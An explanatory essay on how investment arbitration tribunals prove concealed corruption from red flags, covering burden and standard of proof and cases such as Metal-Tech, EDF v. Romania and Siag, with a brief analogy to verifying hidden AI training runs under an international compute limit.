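# Inferring concealed misconduct from red flags in investment arbitration, and whether the method could reveal hidden AI training or capabilities

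## Corruption defences in investment arbitration and the vocabulary of proof

In investment arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim against the state that hosts its investment, usually under a treaty, before a panel of arbitrators. The investor typically complains that the state took its property or treated it unfairly. Sometimes the state raises a corruption defence, arguing that the claim must fail because the investor got its contract or licence through bribery. Tribunals rarely have a witness to the bribe or a record of it, so they reason from the surrounding facts, such as a very large fee to a consultant who left no trace of any work, or a consultant who is a minister's brother. Lawyers call these facts red flags and disagree about how much they can prove.

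### Who sues whom, and why the state alleges bribery

Most claims start from a bilateral investment treaty, an agreement in which two states each promise to protect the other's investors. Each state usually also consents in the treaty to future arbitration, a standing offer that an investor accepts by filing a claim. Duggal notes in *Principles of evidence in investor-state arbitration* (2019) that investors mostly prefer to file at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group. A tribunal ordinarily has three members, one appointed by each side and a third who presides.

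ICSID's *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. The Republic of Uzbekistan* (2013) is one case that took this course. An Israeli metals company filed it in January 2010, after its joint venture with two Uzbek state-owned firms collapsed, and the tribunal gave its award in October 2013. The company sought about $174 million, according to *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2018), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

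The state usually raises corruption because it is the defendant and the defence can end the whole claim, and the investor denies it for the same reason. Sometimes a party alleges corruption as part of its own claim, or arbitrators grow suspicious without prompting. A bribe needs an official to take it, so a state that pleads corruption as a defence relies on the misconduct of its own officials, and it escapes liability if it succeeds. The ICSID tribunal in Metal-Tech conceded that such outcomes often look unsatisfactory, but reasoned that a tribunal cannot help a party that has engaged in a corrupt act, whatever the other party did. IISD records that the tribunal made one small adjustment by requiring each side to pay its own costs, because the state had shared in the corruption.

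### What a finding of corruption does to the claim

A tribunal can dispose of a claim at three stages. Jurisdiction concerns whether the tribunal has the power to hear the dispute, which in a treaty case depends on what the two states consented to. Admissibility concerns whether a tribunal with that power should nevertheless refuse to hear the particular claim. The merits concern whether the state broke its obligations to the investor. Tribunals have not settled whether illegality is a matter of jurisdiction, admissibility or the merits.

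In Metal-Tech, the corruption defence went to jurisdiction because of how the treaty defined investments. Uzbekistan had consented to arbitrate disputes "concerning an investment", and the treaty defined investments as assets "implemented in accordance with the laws and regulations" of the host state. Uzbek law forbids bribery, so an asset that the investor set up through bribery was not an "investment" under the treaty, and the state had never agreed to arbitrate about it. Lawyers call a clause like this a legality requirement. The ICSID tribunal confined it to non-trivial breaches of the host state's law, breaches of its rules on foreign investment, and fraud, and had no doubt that corruption fell within that range.

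The parties fought hardest over timing. Uzbekistan read "implemented" as covering the whole life of the investment, including any bribes paid during its operation. Metal-Tech replied that this reading would let a state escape any claim by finding some violation of local law during the investment. The tribunal agreed with Metal-Tech on this point and held that "implemented" meant "established". *Illegality Defences, ICSID Procedures and Practice* (Hodgson, 2021), a set of law-firm training slides, gives the same division as a general rule. Illegality at the start of an investment is a matter of jurisdiction, while illegality during performance is a matter for the merits, since the state's ordinary regulators and courts can deal with it then. A tribunal that infers a bribe therefore also has to determine when it happened.

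Some treaties, including the one between Greece and Uzbekistan, have no such clause. Metal-Tech argued that it could rely on that treaty's definition of investment through the most-favoured-nation clause in its own treaty (a promise to treat the other state's investors no worse than anyone else's). The tribunal disagreed because the promise covers only investments that already qualify for protection. Uzbekistan also argued, as a fallback, that every investment treaty contains an unwritten legality requirement. The tribunal did not decide that question because it had an express clause to apply.

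Tribunals can also reach the same result through public policy. In World Duty Free v. Kenya (2006), the investor's chief executive admitted handing over about $2 million in cash. The chapter *Arbitral Tribunals Upholding Corruption and Fraud Arguments* points out that the claims arose from a contract with the state, not from a treaty. There was therefore no treaty definition to apply. The tribunal held that bribery offends the public policy of most if not all states and, according to the Metal-Tech tribunal, declared the claims inadmissible.

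What a tribunal must find also depends on how the contract is connected to the bribe. *Red Flags or Other Indicators of Corruption in International Arbitration* (2024), guidance from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) Commission on Arbitration and ADR, distinguishes contracts whose purpose is corruption from contracts obtained through corruption. A consultancy agreement that exists to channel money to an official is of the first kind and is void from the outset. The mining licence the official then grants is of the second kind and is voidable, meaning that the injured party may choose to undo it. The evidence has to show what the contract was for in the first case, and that the bribe brought the contract about in the second.

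### Why direct evidence is scarce

The 1997 anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines the offence as intentionally offering, promising or giving an undue advantage to a foreign public official, directly or through an intermediary, so that the official will act or refrain from acting in a way that wins business. Almost every element can be concealed. A promise can be made without a written record, and under the Uzbek law in Metal-Tech the money could go to an official's relative, before or after the favour. Payer and recipient both face punishment if the deal is discovered, so neither has much reason to record or disclose it.

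Police and prosecutors get round this by searching offices and compelling witnesses. Arbitrators cannot enter premises, and they have no subpoena power, meaning they cannot force outsiders to testify or hand over documents. A bank in a third country or a consultant who has moved away can ignore them. Arbitrators can question the parties and order them to produce evidence. If a party fails to produce evidence it should have, the arbitrators may draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against that party. The state has police, but it may not want to use them against its own former ministers, and a tribunal may have reason to doubt what they find once the state is fighting a large claim.

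Tribunals accept circumstantial evidence, which consists of proven facts from which they infer a further fact that nobody observed. The executive in World Duty Free gave direct evidence because he described a payment he had made himself. A ledger showing a large fee to a minister's brother would be circumstantial evidence of bribery, since it proves the fee but the tribunal must infer the bribe. The Metal-Tech tribunal found circumstantial evidence generally acceptable, reasoning that corruption is by nature hard to establish.

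### Burden and standard of proof

The outcome of that reasoning depends on two concepts that lawyers often confuse. The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact remains unproven, and the standard of proof determines how convinced the tribunal must be before it treats the fact as established. Duggal reduces them to two questions, who must prove and how much, and quotes the tribunal in another case, Rompetrol v. Romania, for the view that the burden is absolute while the standard is relative. This means that the party making an allegation always has the burden of proving it, however hard that may be, but the standard can vary with the allegation.

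Suppose a state alleges that an investor's consultant passed part of his fee to a minister, and the burden is on the state. If the tribunal ends up thinking the story exactly as likely to be true as false, the state loses. Now suppose the tribunal thinks it 65% likely. On the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, the state has proved its case, because the story is more likely true than not. If the tribunal demands clear and convincing evidence, a standard above that one and below the criminal standard, 65% will probably not do and the state loses again. The evidence is the same in both versions and so is the party with the burden. (Real tribunals do not put numbers on their conviction.)

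In Metal-Tech the parties disagreed about the burden and standard of proof. Uzbekistan wanted the company to prove that its consultants' fees were legitimate, while the company wanted Uzbekistan to prove bribery by at least clear and convincing evidence. The ICSID tribunal began from the general principle that each party proves the facts on which it relies. But it found that it did not need rules on burden or presumptions to decide the case, because the company's witness had disclosed the payments and the tribunal had asked what they were for. Instead, it would determine whether the evidence established corruption "with reasonable certainty".

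IISD's summary describes the same events as a reversal of the burden of proof. That does not fit the tribunal's own explanation, though the reading is understandable, because the company had to explain itself, could not, and lost. Duggal distinguishes the burden of proof from a burden of evidence, which can pass from one side to the other during the case. A tribunal that asks the investor to account for a strange payment may shift the burden of evidence while the state keeps the burden of proof. In practice the difference can be small. If the investor's case depends on an explanation it no longer has the documents to support, it may lose whichever burden it bears.

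### Where red flags come from

The ICC Commission on Arbitration and ADR defines a red flag as any fact or circumstance that indicates a potential risk that a corrupt practice has occurred. The definition requires only an indication of risk, not proof, which reflects the idea's origins.

According to the Commission, it began with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which the United States enacted in 1977 after the Watergate investigation exposed foreign bribery by many American companies. The Act was the first law in any country against bribery abroad. It covered payments made through agents as well as direct payments to officials, but a company that used an agent could claim not to know what the agent did with the money. Congress first dealt with this by forbidding companies to pay anyone while having "reason to know" that the money would reach an official. Critics objected that this wording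 could make a merely careless manager a criminal. In 1988 Congress replaced the phrase with "knowledge", defined to include wilful ignorance, so that a manager who suspected the truth and took care not to find out was still liable.

The Act does not mention red flags. American enforcement authorities introduced the term soon after 1977 for warning signs that a company ignores at its own risk, and they kept using it when the Act's wording changed. In this first use, a red flag was mainly evidence of the payer's state of mind. If the agent was the minister's cousin and wanted his commission paid into a numbered account, the company could hardly claim not to know where the money was going.

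Companies took up the idea to protect themselves. Other capital-exporting countries began to pass similar laws only after the OECD convention of 1997, and a body of good practice developed alongside them. A responsible company now investigates an agent before hiring him, uses contract terms, audits and training to reduce any risks it finds, and keeps monitoring while the work goes on. A compliance officer who sees a red flag uses it to decide what to do next, either asking more questions or walking away. If the alarm is false, the company loses little more than an agent.

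Arbitration put the same red flags to a third use. A tribunal uses them to decide whether bribery has already taken place, and an honest investor can lose its entire claim because of a false alarm. None of the major anti-corruption treaties contains a provision on red flags, so arbitrators have no treaty guidance on how to adapt them to this use.

The list they know best comes from the corporate world. In 2008 a committee under Lord Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, reported on business ethics at the defence company BAE Systems, at the request of the company's own board. The Metal-Tech tribunal quoted six of its signs, all of which concern an "adviser", the outside agent who helps a company to win business:

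- The adviser lacks experience in the sector.
- The adviser does not live in the country where the customer or the project is.
- The adviser has no significant business presence in that country.
- The adviser asks for urgent payment or an unusually high commission.
- The adviser wants the money in cash or in the form of equity, or wants it sent to a numbered account, to a country unconnected with the deal, or to somebody else altogether.
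- The adviser has a close personal or professional relationship with the government or the customer that could improperly influence the decision.

Each of these may have an innocent explanation. A foreign company hires a local adviser partly because he knows people, and a specialist may well live abroad. The list also omits whether the adviser did any work for the money, which an investigator might check first and which mattered in Metal-Tech, where the company could not document its consultants' services. The company objected that the lists Uzbekistan relied on appeared years after the conduct in question. The ICSID tribunal replied that the lists only assemble factors that any adjudicator with common sense would consider, in 1998 as much as later. That answers the objection as far as the tribunal's own reasoning goes. It would be a weaker answer if a state blamed an investor for lacking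 compliance checks in the 1990s, and the ICC Commission on Arbitration and ADR warns arbitrators against judging old conduct by expectations that had not yet formed.

### The same problem with AI training

Governments that wanted to limit the development of artificial intelligence would face a similar problem of proof. A training run is the computation, on many specialised chips, that produces an AI model. Compute is the amount of calculation in the run, counted in arithmetic operations. A capability is something the finished model can do, such as finding security flaws in software. Under an agreement to halt training at a set limit, the parties would fix the limit beforehand, either as an amount of compute or as a capability that shows up in tests, and each would have to stop any run that reached it. A state or company that continued past the limit would have every reason to hide it, and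 an international body that could not enter its data centres would have only indirect signs. Could that body properly conclude from such signs that a forbidden run had taken place, or that a model could do something its developer had not reported?

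## Whether an accusation of corruption needs stronger proof

The main sets of arbitration rules do not fix a standard of proof, so each tribunal that hears an accusation of bribery has to choose one. Some require clear and convincing evidence because the charge is serious and a finding can end an investor's claim. Others apply the balance of probabilities, reasoning that bribery is already hard to prove because the people involved hide it, and that it should not require stronger proof than a breach of contract.

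Some tribunals decline to choose between the ordinary standard of proof and a stricter one. In Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine (2007), the arbitrators said they would not propose a solution for "the current uncertainty about the standard of proof", and in Metal-Tech the tribunal asked only for "reasonable certainty". Duggal, who quotes the Tokios passage, objects that a party that does not know the standard cannot tell how much evidence to bring. But he also quotes a committee that reviewed the award in Continental Casualty v. Argentina and held that a tribunal need not name any standard.

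### The bribe request in EDF v. Romania

Lawyers on both sides of the argument often cite EDF v. Romania (2009), in which the investor made the accusation of corruption. EDF (Services) Limited, a Jersey company unconnected with the French electricity firm, ran duty-free shops at Romania's three international airports through a joint venture with state-owned companies. When EDF tried to extend the venture, its partners successfully challenged its right to do so. An emergency decree then cancelled the venture's licences, and EDF could not bid for them at the auctions that followed because the authorities had disqualified it. The venture went bankrupt. EDF claimed more than $130 million, according to *ICSID Tribunal Confirms that Allegations of Corruption Must Be Substantiated* (Whitsitt, 2009).

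Lawyers sometimes call this using corruption as a sword, in contrast to the state's use of it as a shield. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Corruption as a Sword in Investor State Arbitrations* (2018) explains that such claims usually concern bribes that an official requested but never received, because an investor that paid would itself have taken part in the corruption.

EDF said its troubles came from refusing to pay a bribe. *Proving Corruption in International Arbitration*, a 2010 article by Partasides, a London lawyer who mostly represents investors, gives the fullest short account of EDF's story. In August 2001, according to EDF, its chairman met the prime minister's chief of cabinet in the car park of a Hilton hotel and turned down a request for $2.5 million. In October, a state secretary allegedly repeated the request to one of the venture's managers at her home in Bucharest. Romania called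 both officials as witnesses, and both denied the allegations. Romania also said that EDF had not complained at the time, and that the national anti-corruption authority had looked into the allegation and cleared the officials. It said the decree applied to other duty-free businesses too and was part of the country's preparation for joining the European Union.

The arbitrators therefore had one side's word against the other's. Twelve days before the hearing planned for May 2008, EDF asked the tribunal to admit an audio recording of the conversation at the state secretary's home. EDF said a journalist had handed over the recording that same day. The tribunal postponed the hearing, took four more submissions on the recording, and refused to admit it in ICSID's *Procedural Order N° 3*.

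Its main reason was that nobody could authenticate the file. EDF did not produce the original tape. The beginning and end were missing, and less than 27 minutes remained of a meeting that had lasted about 90. Romania's expert counted 20 breaks in the sound and warned that skilled editing can be impossible to detect in a copy, while EDF's expert attributed the breaks to a voice-activated recorder. The tribunal did not choose between the experts, because only the original could have settled the question. It also held that somebody had made the recording illegally, in a private home and without the speaker's consent, and that admitting it would be contrary to good faith.

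The ICSID tribunal did not believe EDF's account of where the file came from either. EDF's own expert had concluded that the male speaker wore the microphone, probably on his chest. The manager confirmed that the voice was his but said he knew nothing of a recording. The tribunal concluded that the manager had made the recording himself and that EDF had known about it since 2001.

That conclusion is relevant to the argument about proof because it concerned hidden conduct that everyone accused of it denied. The arbitrators inferred EDF's concealment from circumstantial evidence, asking who could have worn the microphone, who stood to gain from a recording, and whether any other explanation was credible. Critics of the higher standard would like tribunals to reason about bribery in much the same way.

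In the final award, the arbitrators dismissed all of EDF's claims. They acknowledged that corruption is "notoriously difficult to prove" but held that such a serious accusation, which involved officials at the highest level of government, required clear and convincing evidence. They found that EDF's evidence fell far short of that standard. They also thought EDF's witnesses lacked credibility, though they had doubts about Romania's witnesses as well. Partasides attacks the standard they used but accepts the result. EDF would probably have lost on the balance of probabilities too, so the case is better evidence of how arbitrators justify a high standard than of what difference the standard makes.

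The EDF tribunal also claimed a "general consensus" in favour of a high standard, but counts of past cases show less agreement. A survey of arbitral cases that Antonio Crivellaro published in 2003, which the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright cites, found a standard of clear and convincing evidence, or something similar, in 14 of 24 cases. Another account, which Duggal quotes, gives 14 of 25, with a low standard in only one, and may well describe the same cases. Tribunals that named a standard mostly named a high one, but a large minority of cases falls outside that group. Tribunals also worded the high standard differently. In an ICC arbitration brought by Westinghouse against the Philippines and its power company, the tribunal asked in 1991 for "more than a mere preponderance", while the tribunal in the older Hilmarton case wanted proof "beyond doubt", which resembles the criminal standard.

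### Why some tribunals want more

The clearest statement of the idea that a serious accusation needs stronger proof is in Siag v. Egypt (2009), although nobody in that case alleged a bribe for an investment. Mr Siag, who had been an Egyptian national, claimed compensation from Egypt over land near Taba. A person cannot use ICSID to sue a state of which he is a national, but the tribunal had already ruled that Mr Siag lost his Egyptian nationality when he became Lebanese and failed to apply in time to keep it. Egypt then argued that he had become Lebanese by fraud. If that were true, he would never have lost his Egyptian nationality, and the case would have ended.

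Egypt relied on letters from Lebanese officials who had searched the registers and found no trace of Mr Siag. He had an extract from the civil register, a nationality certificate and two passports, and he pointed to outside reports that Lebanon's registers were in disorder. The ICSID tribunal held that Egypt had to prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and that it had failed to do so. The tribunal reasoned that most legal systems require strong proof of serious allegations such as fraud. It also compared its standard with the one in sports arbitrations over doping, where the panel must reach "comfortable satisfaction" that the athlete broke the rules.

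Siag is a weaker precedent than one would expect from how often it is cited. Mr Siag's lawyers proposed the standard of proof that the tribunal adopted, and Egypt focused on the burden of proof and never argued for a lower standard.

*Dissenting Opinion of Professor Francisco Orrego Vicuña*, by one of the three arbitrators, opposed requiring clear and convincing evidence, which it considered an American standard that an international tribunal had no duty to adopt. Orrego Vicuña preferred to infer the truth from circumstances that all supported the same conclusion. Mr Siag had paid $5,000, a large sum because of the civil war, to a Lebanese lawyer whose first name and address he could no longer give. He had wanted the papers to avoid military service in Egypt, and no official record matched them. Orrego Vicuña concluded that money had changed hands improperly and would have dismissed the claim.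 But he also trusted the Lebanese officials' letters more than his colleagues did and thought that Mr Siag had to prove his own nationality, so they disagreed about more than the standard of proof.

Besides the gravity of the accusation, tribunals point to the consequences of a finding, since the investor can lose all its protection. Norton Rose Fulbright cites World Duty Free and Fraport v. Philippines as cases where tribunals gave this reason for a higher standard. World Duty Free is a poor example of the standard at work, because the investor's chief executive had admitted the payment. The point about consequences is still fair, because a finding of bribery can wipe out a claim for a lawful business worth far more than the bribe, whereas an ordinary civil finding leads to an award in proportion to the loss.

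States may also be tempted to invent a corruption charge, or at least to raise it late, because a new government that regrets its predecessor's contracts can save a great deal of money by showing that they were obtained through bribery. The tribunal in Himpurna v. PLN (1999), a dispute between an American-owned power company and Indonesia's state electricity corporation, observed that states tend to argue illegality after economic or political upheavals have changed their policies, and it urged great caution towards such arguments. The arbitrators acknowledged that cronyism harms millions of people, but they found no evidence of corruption in this case and refused to make one foreign investor a scapegoat for what others might have done.

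The arbitrators in Himpurna required proof of corruption but not unusually strong proof, although later writers cite the case in favour of caution. In the passage that Partasides quotes, they rejected "rumours or innuendo", as would any tribunal deciding on the balance of probabilities. Their suspicion of the state's motives is a reason to examine its witnesses closely. It does not by itself show that a tribunal should still find for the investor if it believes those witnesses after examining them.

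Duggal, who favours the higher standard, adds that corruption is easy to allege and hard to disprove. He argues that if an accuser had only to show that a senior official more likely than not took a bribe, the official's side would have to prove that no bribe took place, which an innocent person may be unable to do. This is a real concern, but it bears more on who has the burden of proof than on how strong the proof must be. On the balance of probabilities, an accuser without evidence still loses, even if the other side stays silent. The other side has to answer only once there is enough evidence to make bribery probable. The Siag tribunal used the same concern as a reason not to reverse the burden of proof.

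### Why others keep the ordinary standard

Partasides became interested in the subject through his involvement in World Duty Free, where the claimant itself supplied the proof of bribery. He did not expect many more claimants to do so, and he asks how arbitrators can match the ingenuity of people who hide their bribes.

His complaint about EDF is that the tribunal acknowledged how hard corruption is to prove and in the next breath made it harder. Duggal starts from the same fact and reaches the opposite conclusion, because he has in mind a dishonest accuser, while Partasides has in mind a dishonest briber. If concealment works well, the evidence against a guilty party will often be good enough to make bribery probable and not good enough to make it clear. A higher standard helps precisely the people who hid their tracks with moderate success. (Those who hid them perfectly win under any standard.)

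Partasides does not want tribunals to lower the standard of proof either. He notes that some bodies have lowered it where claimants could not be expected to have good records. The United Nations Compensation Commission required only a "reasonable minimum" of evidence for some of its claims, and the tribunal for dormant Swiss bank accounts required only plausibility. But those bodies processed masses of claims, sometimes under a policy of helping the claimants, and he thinks a tribunal judging one party's liability should be stricter. He also rejects a proposal by Karen Mills, an American lawyer with long experience in Indonesia, that the accused party should have to prove its honesty as soon as there is a "reasonable indication" of corruption. He would keep the burden of proof on the accuser, who would have to show that corruption was more likely than not. He would expect the accused to give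 a real answer to plausible evidence, and would let tribunals draw inferences about corruption as they would about any other fact.

His model is the English civil courts, which limits how widely his argument applies, and he says that he did not survey courts around the world. Kantor, an arbitrator and former member of the World Bank's Sanctions Board, notes in *The Burden of Persuasion and Weight of Proof for Claims of Corruption* (2022) that many common-law jurisdictions require clear and convincing evidence of fraud. He adds that judges in civil-law countries may simply ask whether the evidence has persuaded them, without distinguishing degrees of persuasion. A tribunal may include lawyers from both traditions. No general consensus of national laws supports either the EDF tribunal's approach or the English rule.

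A more general reason for the ordinary standard is that arbitration is not a criminal trial. Duggal quotes M. Aghahosseini, who has written on evidence before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, on the difference. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because they consider it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. In a civil case the two sides have equal rights, and any threshold other than "more likely than not" favours one of them. Duggal cites this to show that the criminal standard should not apply in arbitration. But if the reasoning holds, it is an equally strong objection to the intermediate standard he prefers.

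Several tribunals have moved in this direction. In Churchill Mining v. Indonesia (2016), a case about forged documents, the tribunal applied the balance of probabilities and added that implausible facts need more persuasive evidence. The tribunal in Niko v. Bapex and Petrobangla (2019), which concerned companies in Bangladesh, did not formally choose a standard. It quoted with approval Aloysius Llamzon, who wrote a book on corruption in investment arbitration, for the view that a tribunal needs high confidence in evidence of corruption but that the standard of proof need not be higher for that reason. In Vale v. BSG Resources (2019), a dispute between two companies, the tribunal said it started from the balance of probabilities but also referred to a "high evidentiary threshold" for fraud. Norton Rose Fulbright concludes from these awards that clear and convincing evidence is no longer the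 default.

That may overstate the change. When a tribunal starts from the balance of probabilities and then sets a high threshold for fraud, the parties have to guess how much more proof it requires. The firm explains that the evidence must be strong but need not all point overwhelmingly one way, and few supporters of the "clear and convincing" standard would dispute that. Partasides raises the same difficulty about English courts, which require "cogent" evidence of fraud, and asks whether that is only another name for clear and convincing evidence. He thinks not, because in his reading arbitrators apply "clear and convincing" rigidly, while judges consider what evidence each side could reasonably have produced. On that view, the harm comes partly from the rigidity that the phrase encourages.

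### The World Bank's rule

The World Bank also deals with accusations of corruption, against contractors on projects it finances, and has a written standard of proof. When its investigators believe that a contractor has paid bribes, a contested case can go on appeal to the Sanctions Board, an independent tribunal that can bar the firm from future Bank-financed work. Under the rules Kantor sets out, which date in this form from 2016, the investigators must show that it is "more likely than not" that the contractor engaged in the misconduct. If they do, the contractor must show that it is more likely than not that its conduct did not amount to misconduct. The Board may infer intent and knowledge from circumstantial evidence.

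Reversing the burden matters mainly when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the investigators make bribery look probable and the contractor's reply brings the Board back to complete uncertainty, the contractor loses under the Bank's rule, whereas the accuser would lose under the usual rule. If the reply makes innocence even slightly more likely than guilt, the contractor wins under both. Kantor knew of no arbitral tribunal that had accepted such a shift in a corruption case.

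The Bank's practice gives some support to the ordinary standard. A firm that depends on development projects may not survive exclusion by the Bank, and Kantor points out that employees who had nothing to do with a bribe can lose their jobs. The Bank still uses the lower standard, so severe consequences evidently do not force an institution to adopt a higher one.

However, they do not show that arbitrators should copy it. The Bank has a duty to ensure that its money is properly used, and its Board decides whether to trust a contractor with more of it. The Bank can therefore reasonably exercise some caution, even if that disadvantages the contractor. An investor in arbitration is seeking compensation for something it says the state has already taken. The Bank also has the right to audit its contractors' books, while the contractors have almost no right to see the Bank's files. An investigator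 with those advantages should be able to produce better evidence than an investor who has heard a request for money in a car park.

### Grave charges and improbable ones

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how serious an accusation is with how improbable it is. Partasides quotes an example that separates the two, from a 2001 English judgment, Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman. If someone reports seeing a large animal walking in Regent's Park in London, it would take better evidence to persuade a sensible person that it was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian, because dogs are much more common in the park.

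In both cases the question is whether the animal was more likely than not what the witness says it was. The lioness requires more evidence because it is less likely to begin with, so its probability has to rise further to pass one half. A higher standard of proof would require an observer who has already seen the photograph and heard the witnesses, and who now thinks the animal probably was a lioness, to keep treating the report as unproved. That could be justified if acting on a false report would cause great harm, but not by the rarity of lionesses, which the observer has already taken into account.

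Fraud is unusual, which already makes evidence of it less persuasive, so anyone who also raises the standard of proof for that reason counts the same fact twice.

Some of the authorities cited for a higher standard support the ordinary one when read this way. Duggal quotes a leading textbook, Redfern and Hunter, for the view that arbitrators are more rigorous about proof the more "startling" a proposition is. A startling proposition is an unlikely one, so it already takes more evidence to prove on the balance of probabilities. He also quotes Jeffrey Waincymer, who writes that the legal standard stays constant while the evidence needed to meet it varies.

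Serious accusations are often unlikely to be true, because most people do not commit serious wrongs most of the time, but some are likely. If a ministry has sold every mining licence it issued in the past five years, an accusation that it sold one in the sixth is not surprising. It is still just as serious, since the investor could lose everything. The reasoning in Rehman would then give no ground for demanding unusually strong evidence, and only an argument about the harm of a mistaken finding could justify that demand.

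Arbitrators are understandably nervous about this implication. In one case against the Czech Republic, an investor relied partly on the general level of corruption in the country, and the tribunal called it "deeply unattractive" to reason that everyone knows the country is corrupt and so there was corruption here. But a tribunal that wants more evidence because bribery is rare among reputable companies is also relying on a belief about how a group behaves. To be consistent, it would have to let such background facts count both for and against an accusation, while refusing to find against anyone on those facts alone. Their weight depends on how closely they concern the deal in question. A record of sales by the same minister is much more informative than a country's place in an international ranking.

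The EDF tribunal gave a different kind of reason for requiring stronger proof, which was that the accusation involved officials at the highest level. Nathan O'Malley, whom Duggal quotes on the higher standard, holds that the gravity of a claim depends on what it alleges, not on the rank of the accused. Rank does affect the availability of evidence, but that is a reason against requiring stronger proof. According to a United Nations handbook on corruption quoted by Norton Rose Fulbright, senior officials can often impede investigations and destroy or conceal evidence. A junior customs officer has fewer ways to do this. If tribunals demand the strongest proof against the people best able to suppress evidence, the most damaging corruption will be the hardest to prove.

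### Who bears the mistakes

With improbability set aside, a higher standard of proof is justified only if wrongly finding corruption is a worse mistake than missing it. A higher standard makes tribunals less likely to find a bribe that nobody paid or asked for, but more likely to miss a real one. Nobody can settle which mistake is worse by counting errors, because the bribes that tribunals miss stay hidden. The answer also depends on which side made the accusation.

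| Who alleges corruption | If the tribunal finds it wrongly | If the tribunal misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The state, as a defence | An honest investor loses its claim, and the state may keep what it took | The public may have to compensate an investor that bribed its way in |
| The investor, as part of its claim | The public may have to pay for something that did not happen, and innocent officials lose their reputation | An investor that refused to pay may go without a remedy |

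The case for a higher standard is strongest where the state raises corruption as a defence. The state gains directly from the finding, and its police and prosecutors could have looked for evidence before the arbitration began. Norton Rose Fulbright accepts that a higher standard is easier to justify there. An investor accusing a state has no such powers, and the officials it accuses may control the police and prosecutors. In EDF the arbitrators applied the demanding standard to the investor, which had less access to the evidence. They also held that a request for a bribe counts as the state's own act only if the official made it on the government's behalf and not for personal gain. An investor that refuses to pay and then complains must therefore meet the demanding standard and also prove that the official acted for the government, even though officials usually seek bribes for themselves.

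Even a state may struggle to prove what its own officials did. Mills points out that the public body harmed by a corrupt project may lack access to the evidence, or the officials who profited may forbid it to use the evidence it has. A change of government can remove that obstacle, which is one innocent reason why states sometimes discover corruption late, and only after a political upheaval. The timing that made the Himpurna tribunal suspicious is therefore consistent with either an opportunistic government or an honest one that has just gained access to its predecessor's files.

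The host state's public has the most to lose when a tribunal misses a bribe, and it has no seat in the proceedings. Partasides gives the example of Equatorial Guinea, where he reports that over 60% of people lived on less than a dollar a day although national income per head was higher than in Italy or South Korea. He regards corruption as certainly one of the causes. People in such a country may already have paid for a bribe through a licence sold too cheaply or a road that cost too much. If a tribunal then misses the bribe and orders compensation, their taxes also go to the company that corrupted their officials. Competitors that refused to pay bribes lose as well, and Partasides, whose clients are mostly investors, counts them among the victims.

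A false finding of corruption can hurt the same public, though less visibly. Investors who think a state can escape its debts by alleging bribery will demand a higher return or stay away. A correct finding may not help the people harmed by the corruption either. The state avoids paying an award, but the official may keep the bribe, and whoever now runs the government decides what happens to the mine or the airport.

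Wrongly finding or missing corruption does more harm when a tribunal must either dismiss the whole claim or treat the investor as honest. Kantor, writing about commercial arbitration, describes a middle course in which the tribunal awards the claimant what it put in but no profit, and does not let the other side keep the benefit of its own misconduct. A tribunal cannot do this if it decides at the outset that corruption deprives it of jurisdiction. Under this remedy, a wrongly accused investor would at least recover its outlay, and a guilty one would collect its profits only if it escaped detection. The argument that the consequences of a corruption finding justify a higher standard of proof would then be much weaker.

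## Whether red flags are proof or only leads

After settling on a standard of proof, a tribunal still has to decide what evidence can meet it. Some arbitrators treat a large enough collection of red flags as proof of bribery. Others treat a red flag as a reason to look for proof, and reject the allegation if they find nothing more. Both groups accept circumstantial evidence, but they disagree about cases in which the suspicious facts are true and have no good explanation, yet nobody has traced any money to an official.

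### Cases where the signs were enough

In Spentex v. Uzbekistan (2016), the main red flags were the size and timing of the fees an Indian investor promised to consultants. The fees were very large, and the investor promised them on the eve of a tender in Uzbekistan. The investor's Dutch company brought the case at ICSID in 2013. According to *In newly unearthed Uzbekistan ruling, exorbitant fees promised to consultants*, a report by the specialist news service IAReporter, the arbitrators viewed the fees as evidence of corruption and dismissed all the claims. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, records in its database of treaty cases that they declined jurisdiction.

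A consultant's high fee and a hiring date just before a tender are more suspicious together than separately. Companies often hire help when they prepare a bid, so the date alone proves little, and a high fee alone may reflect months of difficult work. But a consultant hired on the eve of a tender doesn't have months to work, and the official decision is the obvious thing that could be worth so much to the investor. Still, neither sign shows that an official received or expected anything, so that has to be inferred.

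The arbitrators were evidently confident that Uzbekistan's own officials had taken part in the corruption. IAReporter's *In an innovative award, arbitrators pressure Uzbekistan* describes how they pressed the state to donate to a United Nations anti-corruption initiative and threatened it with an adverse costs order if it refused. They also proposed that future treaties should penalise states for corruption. It is hard to see why else they would put a winning state under such pressure.

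The tribunal in ICC Case No. 13914 (2008) had less to infer, because it had established that the claimant paid officials of an important state-owned company, and only the purpose of the payments was in doubt. The claimant had no credible explanation for them, and its expenses and accounts were opaque. The ICC Commission on Arbitration and ADR cites the award as one in which the arbitrators pointed to several red flags and found clear and convincing evidence of bribery.

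*Corruption Allegations in Arbitration*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, proposes making this kind of reasoning a general rule for commercial disputes. Arbitrators could draw negative inferences from a single very serious red flag, or from several lesser ones together, unless there was counterevidence or enough other evidence to show that the risk was implausible.

The proposal lets one strong fact suffice, which is an advantage. An unexplained payment into a minister's own bank account is no more suspicious because the country also ranks badly in a corruption index. A known rule would also warn both sides that a serious red flag needs an explanation. But it is hard for an honest party to "rule out the plausibility of the risk". A consultant who went to school with the minister still presents a plausible risk, even with ample evidence that the consultant did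 excellent work. Arbitrators who applied the test strictly could draw the inference against an investor who was more likely innocent than guilty, though the rule would not require them to.

### The reddest of red flags

Arbitrators who regard red flags only as leads can cite Unión Fenosa v. Egypt (2018). A Spanish gas company had invested in a plant at Damietta that turned natural gas into liquid for export. A state-owned company contracted in August 2000 to supply the gas. *Unión Fenosa Gas, S.A. v. Arab Republic of Egypt*, a summary of the case, explains that deliveries fell from 2006 and stopped in 2012, when Egypt was diverting gas to its own consumers. The Spanish company won more than $2 billion, according to IISD's *Egypt found liable for the shut-down of an electricity plant*.

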